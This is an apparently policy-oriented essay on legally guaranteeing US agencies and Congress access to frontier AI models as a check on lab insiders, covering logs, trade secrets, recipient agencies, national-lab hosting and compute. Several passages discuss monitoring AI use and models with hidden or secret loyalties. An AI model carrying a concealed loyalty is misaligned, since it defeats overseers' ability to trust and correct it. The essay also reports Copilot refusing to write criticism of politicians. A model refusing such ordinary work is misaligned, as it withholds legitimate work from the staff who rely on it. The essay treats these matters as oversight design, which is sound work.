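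The dispute also shows that a government can cut off its own agencies. Nearly every department wanted Anthropic's models in April, and the main obstacle was the president's order. Jessica Tillipman, an expert on government procurement law, told Axios that regulating by contract gives huge power to the agency that negotiates the contract, because its position effectively becomes the administration's policy. Other agencies then look for exemptions from what Tillipman called "a failed negotiation by the Pentagon". A guarantee would therefore have to limit the president as well as labs, by requiring written reasons and a short time limit for any suspension. It could also exempt recipients outside the executive branch from suspension.

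Congress could adopt the Pentagon's standard and allow every lawful use, but the executive could then loosen some limits itself, because it writes some of the rules that determine what is lawful. Forethought notes that autonomous weapons are subject only to a Defense Department directive, which officials could withdraw at any time, and that no specific rules cover the military's use of general-purpose AI. Congress could instead let AI companies set the limits, but then company executives would decide what the government may do to check them.

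Congress would do better to list the uses for which a lab must supply its model, such as securing networks, analysing intelligence and investigating the misuse of AI. Agencies would still have to negotiate for surveillance or weapons uses, as they do now. The state would have less than full parity with the lab, which could still refuse some military work. But Congress could pass the guarantee without first settling the argument over autonomous weapons.

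A list in law would also treat all labs alike. RUSI warns that without a common standard each lab has to negotiate alone, and that a company the government has just named a supply chain risk has little leverage to refuse.

### Who sees the logs?

A log of government use would record each request, the model's answer and any actions the model took. Suppose investigators ask a lab's model to trace payments between the lab's founders and a group of generals. If the lab's staff can read the log, they can warn the people under investigation. Now suppose an official asks the model to find out which civil servants have been talking to journalists. If only the official's agency keeps the log, nobody outside the agency will notice the request.

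Many government contracts already forbid the company to retain any data, which protects investigators but also any official who is spying on colleagues. Even without reading requests, a lab could see from its bills that an anti-corruption unit's use had suddenly jumped, which would warn it of a possible investigation. Agencies could avoid this by buying a fixed block of capacity together, so that the lab saw only a total.

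Having an independent body keep the logs could resolve much of the dilemma. Forethought has suggested sending reports of suspicious use to congressional committees or a special court, and strengthening the Government Accountability Office. Other possibilities are outside evaluators and inspectors general, who investigate misconduct within their own agencies.

| Log-keeper | Main advantage | Main weakness |
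|---|---|---|
| Inspector general | Already works inside the agency | The President can dismiss many of them |
| Government Accountability Office | Answers to Congress | Needs more capacity to audit secret uses |
| Congressional committee | Includes the President's opponents | Members may leak or protect their own party |
| Special court | Judges are hard to remove and used to secrets | Depends on others to spot suspicious entries |
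| Outside evaluator such as METR | Understands the models | Has no legal powers and may have ties to labs |

Since none of these is good enough alone, it makes sense to divide the job. The agency's software could encrypt each entry and send it to a special court, which would store the log without routinely reading it. A program could flag suspicious requests as they happened, and the Government Accountability Office could check a random sample. An auditor would need a judge's permission to open the rest. Neither the lab nor the agency could then read or delete the record by itself.

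Forethought is optimistic about this kind of monitoring because AI systems "think out loud" and create records automatically, so in principle they are much easier to audit than officials. But people couldn't keep up with the volume of records, so another AI system would have to do most of the checking. That system should come from a different lab, in case the model under review is secretly loyal to someone.

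The log-keeper could also publish summaries without exposing individual requests. Anthropic has run a pilot in which researchers at Stanford, Oxford and METR used privacy-preserving analysis to study data on how people use its models, and it then released the aggregate results. A similar summary could show that a department had doubled its use of AI for surveillance without revealing whom it was watching.

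### Trade secrets and the METR template

Labs have good reason to worry that officials will leave for a rival or let a model leak. The June order offers to protect developers' confidential information and intellectual property, but a guarantee would need rules on what a lab may withhold. If a lab could withhold anything it considered sensitive, the government would be guaranteed almost nothing.

The closest working template is an arrangement between Anthropic and METR, the nonprofit that assessed the company's research. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had started giving a METR team "employee-like access". Six people from METR now work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment and can use roughly the same internal tools as its own risk assessors. The company compares them to the resident examiners whom regulators place in large banks.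 The team assesses risks and doesn't use the models for government work, but the arrangement shows that outsiders can work inside a lab with much the same tools as its employees.

Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions within narrow categories agreed in advance. These include customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture, according to a Ukrainian news report, Сизов (2026), *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what was removed. But EconoTimes notes that Anthropic decides whether material falls into one of the categories.

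METR's November assessment, which had broader terms and was heavily redacted, shows how much depends on the categories. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, but some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic had removed.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) argues that METR isn't one, because it has too few staff, is too close to the company and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people working on the November assessment, from 12 August to 29 October. SE Gyges wrote a month before Anthropic announced the no-veto rule, which makes METR somewhat more independent but doesn't give it a legal right to access.

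METR acknowledged in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) that its work depends on good relations with companies, and that this had affected decisions such as how readily to challenge redactions. A government log-keeper would be under less of this pressure if the law secured its funding and access. By 15 December 2026, Anthropic plans to publish its own proposal for how governments could support embedded evaluators.

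A guarantee could copy the preset categories, the ban on vetoes and the right to comment on redactions, but a judge, not the lab, should decide whether something falls within a category. Agencies could also borrow from METR's internal rules, which sort information into six levels of confidentiality (METR, 2026). At the strictest level, only researchers working directly on an unreleased model know about it, and they refer to it by a codename. An agency could restrict technical details in the same way but still announce that it had access, to preserve the deterrent.

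Officials can use a model without knowing how the lab trained it, so the lab needn't disclose most of its trade secrets. The law would still have to forbid agencies and their contractors from using the model's answers to train a competing model.

### Refusal and expiry

The June order has no penalty for refusal because participation is voluntary. A binding guarantee could rely on fines, but a lab's leaders might pay them if they expected a model to make them much more powerful. Excluding the lab from government contracts would be worse because it would leave agencies without the model.

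A better term would make a lab's own use of a model depend on the government's. If the lab stopped supplying the model to the government, its staff would also have to stop using it, except for safety tests, until supply resumed. This would remove the insiders' advantage directly. It would work only if inspectors could detect secret use, so executives should also face criminal penalties for lying about it.

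Labs would need protection as well. If a lab has evidence that someone has stolen an agency's login details, or that officials are using the model to monitor political opponents, it should be able to suspend access for a few days while a judge considers the evidence. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that Anthropic warned in its petition that the September ruling exposes companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. The law should therefore forbid officials to retaliate against a lab for refusing uses outside the list or for going to court.

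Finally, Congress has to decide when the guarantee ends. Without an expiry date, agencies could keep powers over private companies long after the reason for them had gone. For any government-led AI project, Forethought recommends sunset clauses, which end a power on a fixed date unless lawmakers renew it. But a sudden end could be dangerous. By April 2026 the Pentagon had built Claude into highly sensitive systems, and replacing it overnight could have left gaps. Agencies should therefore have several months after expiry to move their work elsewhere.

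### An illustrative clause

The following wording is an illustration and doesn't come from any bill. It leaves open which agencies Congress would name.

> 1. **Start.** A developer must let each named agency use a frontier model within 14 days after evaluation begins, or from the day anyone at the developer, or any software acting for it, first uses the model for work other than training or evaluating that model, whichever is earlier.
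> 2. **Version.** The developer must supply the most capable version, tools and updates that any of its staff use for similar work, without adding safeguards.
> 3. **Quantity and price.** An independent arbitrator must set a minimum quantity of computing power each year and a price that covers the developer's costs plus a reasonable margin. The developer must keep supplying the model during any dispute.
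> 4. **Uses.** Agencies may use the model to secure networks, analyse intelligence, plan their work and investigate the misuse of AI. This clause does not authorise mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons.
> 5. **Logs.** Each agency must send an encrypted record of every use to a special court. The developer must not read or keep the agency's requests. The court must give auditors random samples and, for good cause, any other record.
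> 6. **Secrets.** The developer may withhold only customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. The court must decide disputes, and auditors may disclose that the developer withheld something.
> 7. **Refusal and suspension.** If the developer stops supply, its staff must stop using the model, except for safety tests, until supply resumes. The developer may suspend supply for 72 hours on evidence of theft or unlawful use, and longer only if the court agrees. The President may suspend an agency's use for up to 30 days after giving Congress written reasons, and may renew the suspension only with Congress's approval.
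> 8. **Expiry.** This clause ends after five years unless Congress renews it. Agencies may continue existing uses for a further 180 days.

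## Which parts of government would get access?

A law that guaranteed access would have to name the agencies that get it, and no single agency could check lab insiders. The NSA is probably the best at using a model that can hack, but it can't arrest anyone. The FBI can, but it is part of the Justice Department, which answers to the President, who might be on the insiders' side.

The White House order of June 2026 gives the main tasks to the Treasury, the NSA and CISA. They must consult White House advisers and the Commerce Department, acting through NIST, but the order doesn't mention CAISI. The Attorney General's only task is to prosecute people who use AI to break into computers or commit related crimes. Every federal body in the order belongs to the executive branch, and neither Congress nor the courts has a role.

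### The executive agencies

The NSA has secure buildings, staff with security clearances and months of experience with Mythos. But its job is to spy on foreigners, and it generally needs a court order to target an American's communications. It could discover that someone at a lab had broken into a classified network, but the FBI would normally have to investigate that person. The NSA and the military also employ hackers who could use such models for attacks, according to Defense One's *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (2026).

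*Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that a presidential memo in June called for deeper partnerships between national security agencies and AI companies. These partnerships could help the agencies learn what the companies have, but they could also make the agencies slower to accuse a company they depend on.

CISA, the civilian cyber agency, still lacked Mythos on 21 April, two weeks after Anthropic announced the model, according to Axios' *CISA lacks access to Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). It got full access in June, but the White House hadn't yet set clear rules for using it. Officials had discussed having CISA coordinate scans across federal agencies, according to Washington Technology's *White House discussions are weighing giving CISA Mythos access* (2026). An anonymous source cited by CPO Magazine says one CISA team uses Mythos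 to scan government software. These scans could find flaws that a lab's insiders might exploit, but they wouldn't show what those insiders were doing. CISA also has little power to demand a lab's records.

CAISI has tested unreleased models with their safeguards removed, so its staff could probably tell whether a lab's executives had a more obedient version than the one the lab had declared. But they would first need access to that version, and CAISI relies on voluntary agreements for access.

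The Treasury could use a frontier model to look for hidden payments between a lab's founders and public officials. Banks must report suspicious transactions to one of the Treasury's bureaus, and the model could search those reports.

The Justice Department, which includes the FBI, can get warrants, seize computers and prosecute. It was among the departments that received the April email about access to Mythos, according to the Miami Herald. Regulators have narrower powers. For example, the Securities and Exchange Commission could investigate executives who misled shareholders about how they were using a model. But prosecutors and regulators can investigate only when the law may have been broken, and some ways of using AI to gain power are legal.

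### Congress and the courts

Congress can question executives under oath, demand documents and change the law, and its members don't work for the President. But its staff use ordinary commercial chatbots. Both chambers allow ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot, and the House also allows Claude, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight* (2026). The House bought 6,000 Copilot licences in 2025, and staff were using about half of them by August 2026. Copilot refuses to write criticism of politicians or parties, which would be a problem for staff investigating whether a lab had bought political favours.

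House offices also spend very little on the other chatbots. Gizmodo reports that CNBC found $113,740 of spending on ChatGPT and Claude in the year to 31 March, not counting the Senate or the use of free accounts. At the August rate, the median OpenAI researcher would use that many dollars' worth of inference in about 190 days. In March the Library of Congress asked for another $5.4 million for an AI platform, partly to help the researchers who brief lawmakers (Bloomberg Government's *Congress Must Fund AI to Boost Its Research, Librarian Says* (2026)). The money would help Congress analyse legislation but wouldn't give it a right to use unreleased models.

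Labs have told Congress about their most dangerous models without letting it use them. In April 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic briefed House Homeland Security Committee staff on their hacking models while working to give federal agencies access to those models (Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* (2026)).

Lawmakers have also had trouble finding out what the executive branch is doing. On 3 August, five Democratic senators asked the administration which officials decide whether to restrict a model and what legal authority they have, and requested an answer within 30 days (U.S. Senate, 2026). In October, two Democratic senators were asking how much the industry had influenced the secret framework (Gold, 2026, *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*). Congress may press harder from January, when Democrats take the majority (Dille, 2026,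 *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards*).

People familiar with House operations told The Washington Post (in an article carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer) that the House was adopting AI quickly partly to keep up with the executive branch. This is a good argument for giving Congress better models, but giving them to every office would be risky. The Post found that most staff didn't know the rules on using AI. One representative's aide had pasted a chatbot's answer, including the time stamp, into the public record of a defence bill.

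It would be safer to give the strongest models to the Government Accountability Office and a small team of committee staff from both parties. The President can't dismiss the head of that office, who serves a 15-year term. The team would need its own contract and secure computers so that no agency could read its questions or cut off its access.

The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) has published a proposal for another kind of check, in which Congress would ban the executive branch from using certain AI in high-risk areas unless Congress first approved a detailed plan. This would restrain officials even if Congress had no model of its own, but members would then be voting on systems they couldn't try.

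Courts have less need for everyday access because they act only when someone brings them a case. A judge might benefit more from an independent expert who could use the model to check each side's claims. Lawsuits can also be a poor way to get information. The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued for documents about the secret framework and reached an agreement with the administration in September. But officials then declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

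### Forethought's division by ability

Forethought recommends different recipients for different abilities. The last column of the table applies its recommendations to American institutions.

| Ability | Who should have it, according to Forethought | Possible US recipients |
|---|---|---|
| Military research | Few users, with oversight by several government bodies, including the legislature | The Pentagon, with congressional committees supervising |
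| Hacking | People securing critical systems first, especially in AI projects and the military, then others | NSA and CISA, followed by other agencies |
| AI research | Lab employees, auditors and AI safety institutes | CAISI and outside evaluators such as METR |
| Strategy | The public if possible, and otherwise many groups, including all political parties and foreign governments | Both parties in Congress, as well as executive departments |

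Forethought supports sharing AI research ability because auditors need it to find secret loyalties. It also says no small group of executives should have much stronger AI for research than everyone else. If trusted outsiders can't use an ability themselves, Forethought wants them to see records of how others use it.

A frontier model may have all four abilities, but labs can restrict some of them, as Anthropic did with Fable. CISA could get the full model while Congress got a version that was equally good at strategy but wouldn't write cyberattacks. However, restrictions can block legitimate work. A congressional aide who asked Fable whether a lab's security tests were adequate might have got an answer from a weaker model. The Government Accountability Office would therefore need the full model for some investigations.

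### Should intelligence agencies be in charge?

Leicht argued in August 2026 that secrecy could leave intelligence agencies as the only part of government able to act on AI. Because the NSA's tests are classified, officials without clearance can't dispute the results. When the next problem arises, the agency can say nobody else has the information, security or expertise to deal with it. It then gains more of all three, which makes the argument more persuasive next time.

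Leicht also thinks early access will tempt officials to interfere. Once they have a month with each model before its release, they can find something worrying in it and delay the release without formally blocking it.

To prevent this, Leicht wants civilian agencies to stay involved, since that keeps some political oversight and lets Congress correct mistakes. Leicht also wants Congress to pass the FRONTIER Act soon, because laws that it passes in a crisis, such as the PATRIOT Act after the attacks of 11 September 2001, often give the executive more power. Outside evaluators could also help, because if they were better than the NSA at testing models, the agency could no longer claim to be the only competent judge.

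There is a good case for the intelligence agencies, though. Leicht accepts part of it, calling the security argument "too good on the substance" to attack directly. A stolen copy of a model like Mythos could do enormous damage, and every extra agency that holds or uses one gives thieves another way to steal it. Publishing the tests could show foreign hackers which abilities the government worries about most. The NSA was also already using Mythos about two months before CISA had full access, although it isn't clear why CISA had to wait.

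Congress can oversee an agency's work even when it is classified. Its two intelligence committees already do this for the NSA, and a special court reviews some of the agency's surveillance. In some ways the NSA gets closer outside scrutiny than a civilian agency whose work is mostly public. Someone worried about unaccountable officials could reasonably prefer to give a dangerous model to an agency that already has these overseers.

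These are strong reasons to give the NSA access, but much weaker reasons to make it the only recipient. The intelligence committees depend heavily on what the agency tells them, and members can't freely discuss it with outside experts. The NSA also mainly spies on foreigners, so it is badly placed to investigate an American chief executive. Other bodies can meet similar security standards. CAISI already does some of its testing in classified settings, and the Federation of American Scientists points out that several federally funded research centres have secure facilities and technical staff. Giving a few more well-guarded bodies access would end the NSA's monopoly on expertise and add little risk.

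### An example: executives under suspicion

Suppose an engineer discovers that a lab's chief executive and two colleagues have been running an unreleased model on servers that other staff can't see. The engineer has glimpsed two of its jobs, one to find flaws in software that several federal agencies use and the other to plan a campaign to persuade Congress to repeal the government's right of access. The engineer tells the FBI and a congressional committee.

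| Body | Without its own access | With its own access |
|---|---|---|
| NSA and CISA | Look for break-ins on government networks, using weaker tools than the intruders have | Find the flaws the executives' model could find, fix them, and check whether anyone has exploited them |
| CAISI | Ask the lab for the model | Compare the government's version with the executives' version, once the FBI has seized a copy |
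| Treasury | Trace suspicious payments with existing tools | Search many more records for disguised payments |
| FBI and Justice Department | Question staff, get a warrant and seize the servers | Search the seized records faster, and repeat the executives' requests to see what they could have learned |
| Congress and the Government Accountability Office | Demand documents and question the executives in public | Check the executives' technical explanations and work out how the campaign might unfold |
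| Courts | Approve warrants and order the lab to keep its records | Ask an independent expert to test each side's claims |

The FBI's powers matter most in the first job. If the executives used a flaw to break into an agency's network, they probably committed a crime. But if they say they were only doing security research, agents would have to work out what the model found and what happened next. Access would help most with this work, because a weaker model might not understand the attack.

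However, access wouldn't have started the investigation, because the government learned of the servers from the engineer. The executives might also delete the records before the FBI arrived. LawAI's Mackenzie Arnold argues that voluntary reports from AI companies haven't been enough, and that the government needs mandatory incident reports, the ability to investigate incidents, and a better view of how labs use models internally.

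Two proposals in Congress would help with this. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bipartisan House bill, would make companies report certain incidents to the Department of Homeland Security and preserve records, including the model's weights, for investigators, according to the office of Rep. Ted Lieu, a sponsor. The department could also order a lab to slow or shut down a dangerous model (Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026)). A broader draft bill, part of which became the FRONTIER Act, would protect whistleblowers like the engineer, according to Semafor. It would also require licensed auditors to check large labs every six months, with full access to their records, staff and systems (Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*).

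The second job is harder to deal with because lobbying is legal. Unless the executives planned to bribe someone or lie to investigators, the FBI would have nothing to investigate. Members of Congress would have to recognise the campaign and decide how to respond. Congressional staff with a model as good as the executives' could ask it how a company in that position would try to win votes, and compare the answer with what lobbyists told them. Congress therefore has a strong claim to the strategic abilities that Forethought wants to share widely.

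If the President were an ally of the chief executive, the Attorney General could drop the case, and the White House could tell the NSA, CISA, the Treasury and CAISI not to help. The committee could still hold hearings and the Government Accountability Office could still investigate, but they would have to do their own technical analysis. The committee and the Government Accountability Office would most need their own access in this situation, so a guarantee should name them from the start, alongside the NSA, CISA, CAISI and the FBI.

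## Could the Department of Energy's national laboratories host the models?

If congressional investigators used a model on its maker's servers, the company could read their questions or cut off their access. Running a copy on government computers would prevent both. The Department of Energy's national laboratories are an obvious place to do this because one of them, Los Alamos, has already run an OpenAI model on one of its own machines.

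### Three ways to supply a model

Most customers reach a model through the AI company's own servers. An agency that does this needs no chips of its own and gets each new version as soon as the company offers it. But the company can keep a record of the agency's requests unless a contract forbids it, and it can end the service within minutes. Anthropic complied with the June 2026 export controls by disabling Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every customer (Associated Press, *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*, 2026). Parts of the NSA lost access to Mythos 5 that month after the White House imposed limits (DiMolfetta, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*, 2026).

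Alternatively, a cloud company can run the model in data centres that officials have cleared for secret work. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) is the part of the Energy Department that maintains the country's nuclear weapons. In June, NNSA (2026) announced a cloud built with Amazon that can process Secret/Restricted Data, a category that covers nuclear weapons secrets. *CoreWeave & Leidos are building a classified AI cloud for US spies* (Constantin, 2026) describes a similar project for intelligence and defence agencies. The AI lab that made the model needn't see what agencies ask it, but a private company still operates the machines, and that company may have close ties to the lab. In 2025, for example, OpenAI called Microsoft its preferred partner for computing infrastructure.

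With hosting, the AI company hands over a copy of the model's weights, and the government or its contractor runs the model on government machines. If those machines have no outside connection, the company can't switch the model off, read the queries or quietly change how the model behaves. It also can't fix or improve the model unless someone brings in a new copy.

| | Lab's servers | Cleared commercial cloud | Government machines |
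|---|---|---|---|
| Who operates the hardware | The lab or its supplier | The cloud company | The government or its contractor |
| Which company could cut off service | The lab | The cloud company, and perhaps the lab | None |
| Which company could read requests | The lab | Possibly the cloud company | None |
| How a new version arrives | The lab switches it on | The lab sends it to the cloud company, and officials approve it | The lab delivers the weights, and officials approve them |

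In all three cases, a president could still order an agency to stop using the model.

### OpenAI's model at Los Alamos

In January 2025 OpenAI agreed to put one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos. The company's announcement, *Strengthening America’s AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (2025), said that researchers from Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia would share it. These are the three laboratories responsible for American nuclear weapons.

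OpenAI staff arrived that May with armed guards and locked metal briefcases containing the weights of o3, according to Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*. Scientists first used the model for many kinds of research. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Venado’s Yearlong Voyage Powers Vital AI Science* (2025) explains that the lab then moved Venado to a classified network, as it had planned from the start. By 28 August, o3 was running on that network.

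Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) said Venado's new work included studying ageing plutonium and safeguarding against biological threats. NNSA's acting head said AI was already helping staff analyse diagnostic data, design experiments and run their facilities. Scientists type questions at their desks, much as they would with an ordinary chatbot. One laboratory official told Vox that AI might help them find an explosive that wouldn't go off if someone dropped it. Gary Grider, who directs high-performance computing at Los Alamos, was "surprised how fast people became dependent on it".

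The weights reached Los Alamos about a month after OpenAI released o3 to the public. The model was running on the classified network about four months after its release and eight months after OpenAI first announced it. Hosting gave the laboratories control and secrecy, but their scientists got the model later than both the public and OpenAI's own staff.

OpenAI also kept some influence over how the laboratories used o3. It said that it would support their nuclear security work "with careful and selective review of use cases", and that its researchers with security clearances would advise on safety. The company can't see individual questions on a closed network, but a review lets it object to a whole type of work in advance. OpenAI didn't say whether it could veto a use. If a guarantee relied on similar terms, investigators might have to describe their inquiry to the company they were investigating.

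### The Genesis Mission

President Trump launched a much larger programme, the Genesis Mission, in November 2025. The Energy Department leads the programme, which aims to use AI to double the productivity of American science within a decade (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*). The department signed collaboration agreements with 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI (Department of Energy, *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations*).

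The programme grew quickly. By July 2026 its consortium had more than 340 members, and the White House had announced over $5 billion in federal commitments (Burt, 2026, *DoE Fires The $5 Billion Starter Gun For Its AI-Targeted Genesis Mission*). In October the department counted 297 projects in the first year (Department of Energy, 2026, *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence*). Los Alamos and Sandia lead 13 projects, on subjects such as fusion, nuclear fuel and critical minerals (Horwath, 2026, *Los Alamos, Sandia to work on AI projects for Trump’s Genesis Mission*). The programme's national challenges also include designing weapons faster and detecting biological threats early.

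The companies' largest contributions are AI tools and compute credits, which don't involve handing over weights. In October 2026, 11 companies committed $2.4 billion in such tools and credits, according to *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* (Wilkinson, 2026). Nvidia promised $1 billion and AMD, another chipmaker, promised $500 million, while OpenAI promised $200 million. Credits normally pay for work on a company's own servers, so they let scientists use more AI but leave the company in control of it.

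These contributions are also voluntary. Host (2026) reports in *Genesis Mission's Unique Contracting Model Spurs Industry Contributions* that companies take part in the hope of future revenue. A company that lost that hope could stop contributing. LawAI points out that the order creating the programme left open who could use its platform, how officials would vet users and whether the platform would serve science broadly or only national security. A congressional investigator therefore couldn't assume that Genesis would provide a place to work.

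### What the laboratories can run in late 2026

The model Los Alamos has publicly named on Venado is still o3, although the laboratory may have installed a newer one without announcing it. If it hasn't, scientists on the classified network are using a model about two years behind those available to OpenAI's staff.

Venado's hardware is also getting old. It has 2,560 Nvidia Grace Hopper chips, which suit AI work, and 920 ordinary processor chips. It was the world's 19th-fastest supercomputer in August 2025 and 22nd by the following April. Three laboratories share it and also need it for simulations.

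The laboratories are adding newer machines. Lux, the first Genesis supercomputer, went live at Oak Ridge in Tennessee in November 2026 (Amir, 2026, *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer*). It runs on AMD chips, and its uses range from nuclear fusion to weather prediction. Los Alamos is getting two machines, Mission and Vision, with Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin chips. Vox reported in April that both would debut that summer, but in July NNSA (2026) said it expected full deployment in 2027 and 2028.

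Los Alamos got the first Cray-1 in 1976, when it could still expect to have the best computer in the world. But Aric Hagberg, who leads the lab's computational sciences division, told Vox that in AI, "we find ourselves not in a leadership role here."

### The case for the laboratories

Los Alamos has already persuaded a leading AI company to give up physical control of a model's weights, which many companies would resist, and has run the model on a closed network. It could build on its existing security arrangements and trained staff, while another agency would have to negotiate those arrangements and train people to run the system.

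The laboratories also have people who can judge whether a model's answer is dangerous. An ordinary official might not recognise a useful step towards a biological weapon, but Los Alamos scientists had worked with OpenAI on assessing that risk before the Venado agreement. Laboratory staff are used to handling secrets, too. Some of the nuclear data at Los Alamos is so sensitive that staff keep it on magnetic tapes, off the network.

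Hosting the models at the national laboratories would make it easier to adapt them to classified work. Sandia, Los Alamos and Livermore have prototyped a model that learns from data at all three sites without first pooling the data. Si Hammond, a program director quoted by Sandia Lab News, said NNSA would need a lasting ability to train and retrain models "with our classified datasets". No laboratory would want to send that data to a company's servers. The AI company would still have to permit retraining of its model, and a guarantee of operational use alone wouldn't require it to.

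The laboratories can offer AI companies data in return. *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs’ AI Partnerships*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that AI companies are running short of high-quality training data. The laboratories have decades of scientific records, and their supercomputers can simulate nuclear reactions and decaying materials on a scale nobody else can match. An AI company might accept a duty to deliver its newest model weights in exchange for some of the unclassified results, much as airlines pledge aircraft to the military to get its business.

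Finally, the scientists are at some distance from politics. Triad National Security, a private contractor, manages Los Alamos for NNSA and employs its staff, so a president can't simply fill the laboratory with political allies. This advantage is limited, because the department chooses the contractor, pays for the work and decides what the laboratory's machines are for. The Genesis Mission shows how much a White House can redirect in a year. In November 2026 the mission's leader, Darío Gil, was rejecting reports that his office had diverted research funds to the mission, according to Zhang.

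### The case against

The laboratories exist to do science and maintain weapons. They have no duty to investigate company executives or advise Congress, and when money or chips are short, their own missions come first. Vox reports that Venado's move to the classified network cut off several ongoing research projects. An inspector general halfway through an inquiry could lose access in the same way.

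The laboratories also buy new computers too slowly to keep pace with AI models. According to Vox, a supercomputer at Los Alamos has a working life of three to five years, and AI companies can release several generations of models in that time. Many of the older machines suit physics better than AI. Simulating a weapon takes very precise arithmetic, while a language model can run on less precise arithmetic if it has enough fast memory. Gil said in Nextgov's *Energy expects Genesis Mission will double R&D productivity in coming decade* (2026) that the department needed "a new generation of AI supercomputers".

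Security approvals add to the delay. A team at Sandia National Laboratories took seven months to get a new research network authorised and move more than 450 devices onto it, a process that typically takes 18 to 24 months. If a laboratory had taken seven months to approve a system for Mythos, starting on the day Anthropic's staff got the model, it would have finished in late September 2026, more than three months after Anthropic released Mythos 5. Officials could reduce the delay by approving the machines once and then checking only the new weights. OpenAI delivered o3 within about four months of signing its agreement, so the work needn't take years.

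Even a fast national laboratory would depend on the AI company for every update. The company might be unable to switch off the hosted model, but it could stop sending new ones. It could also deliver the weights without the harness or the software that runs them efficiently. A guarantee would have to cover the harness, the software and help from the engineers who understand them.

Hosting a model also gives spies another copy to steal, and CSIS considers unreleased weights especially valuable to countries with less computing power. A closed network makes remote theft much harder, but CSIS warns that such networks aren't immune and that the less restricted systems around them offer other ways in. It adds that if foreign hackers went after commercial AI secrets at a nuclear weapons laboratory, American officials might mistake the break-in for preparation for an attack on nuclear systems, and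 retaliate. RAND, another research organisation, has warned that if AI improves rapidly, protecting weights well enough will require investment to start immediately.

The Mythos tests make it harder to be confident that classified networks are secure. Senator Mark Warner, citing the head of the NSA, told a hearing in June that the model "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. A laboratory that hosted such a model would have to protect the weights from theft and also keep the model out of everything else on the network, including the nuclear data. Keeping the model and the data on separate machines would be safer, but it would cost more and be less useful to weapons scientists, who want the model to work with that data.

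### A check on insiders or a research tool?

So far, the national laboratories have used the model they host, OpenAI's o3, for research. The known users are scientists at three weapons laboratories, and nobody has announced using it to oversee an AI company. Los Alamos got o3 after its public release, so OpenAI's leaders lost no advantage by providing it.

Hosting could still be a valuable part of a guarantee, because it offers privacy from the AI company and service that the company can't interrupt. How much these benefits matter depends on the job. A six-month-old model could probably do most of the work of sorting through records for investigators tracing payments between a company's founders and a group of generals, and secrecy would matter more to them than the lost ability. But an agency trying to find software flaws before a company's insiders could exploit them would need a model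 as good as theirs, so a two-year-old copy would be close to useless even if it were secure.

Agencies would therefore do best with both kinds of access. They could use the newest model through the AI company's servers or a cleared cloud for most work, and keep a hosted copy for sensitive inquiries and for times when the company refused service. The law could require the company to deliver new weights within, say, 60 days of first internal use, which would allow time for security checks while keeping the hosted copy reasonably current. If the company's model had a hidden loyalty, the hosted copy would have it too, so investigators would also want a hosted model from a rival company.

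The national laboratories could run that reserve for the NSA, CISA and the FBI, on chips that the weapons programmes couldn't claim. They would be a poor choice as Congress's only host, because the Energy Secretary answers to the President and could close the service during a dispute. Congress could instead pay for a smaller machine under the Government Accountability Office's control, and hire people who have worked at Los Alamos to set it up.

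## Is computing power the real limit on government use?

An agency with a right to use a frontier model can get only as much work from it as the available chips can produce, whether the model runs on government machines or the lab's own servers. This limit is severe for some jobs, but others need little inference compute.

### What extra computing power buys

With more chips, an agency can run more copies of a model at once and divide a job among them. It can also let each copy reason for longer, or try the same job several times and keep the attempt that worked.

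In April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that Anthropic's Mythos completed all 32 steps of an attack on a simulated company network in three of ten attempts. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, the word fragments a model reads and writes. If that success rate holds and the attempts are independent, an agency with enough computing power for one attempt has about a 30% chance of success, while an agency with enough for ten has about a 97% chance of succeeding at least once. Repeated attempts help only if someone can tell which one succeeded, which is easy for a break-in but much harder for advice on foreign policy.

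A chip that serves an agency can't serve the lab's customers or researchers at the same time. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. He also thinks better algorithms explain most of the recent growth in what models can do. If Kaplan is right about compute, a lab that gives an agency a large block of chips slows its own research.

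### The dispute over Mythos

In late April 2026, the White House objected to Anthropic's plan to give roughly 70 more companies access to Mythos, which about 50 organisations, including the NSA, could already use. It objected partly because it feared misuse. It also worried that Anthropic didn't have enough computing power to serve 120 organisations without making the model less useful to the government, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. Officials including David Sacks, then an AI adviser to the White House, believed that Anthropic had less capacity than its competitors (The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access*). Anthropic had signed new supply deals, but the extra chips would take time to arrive.

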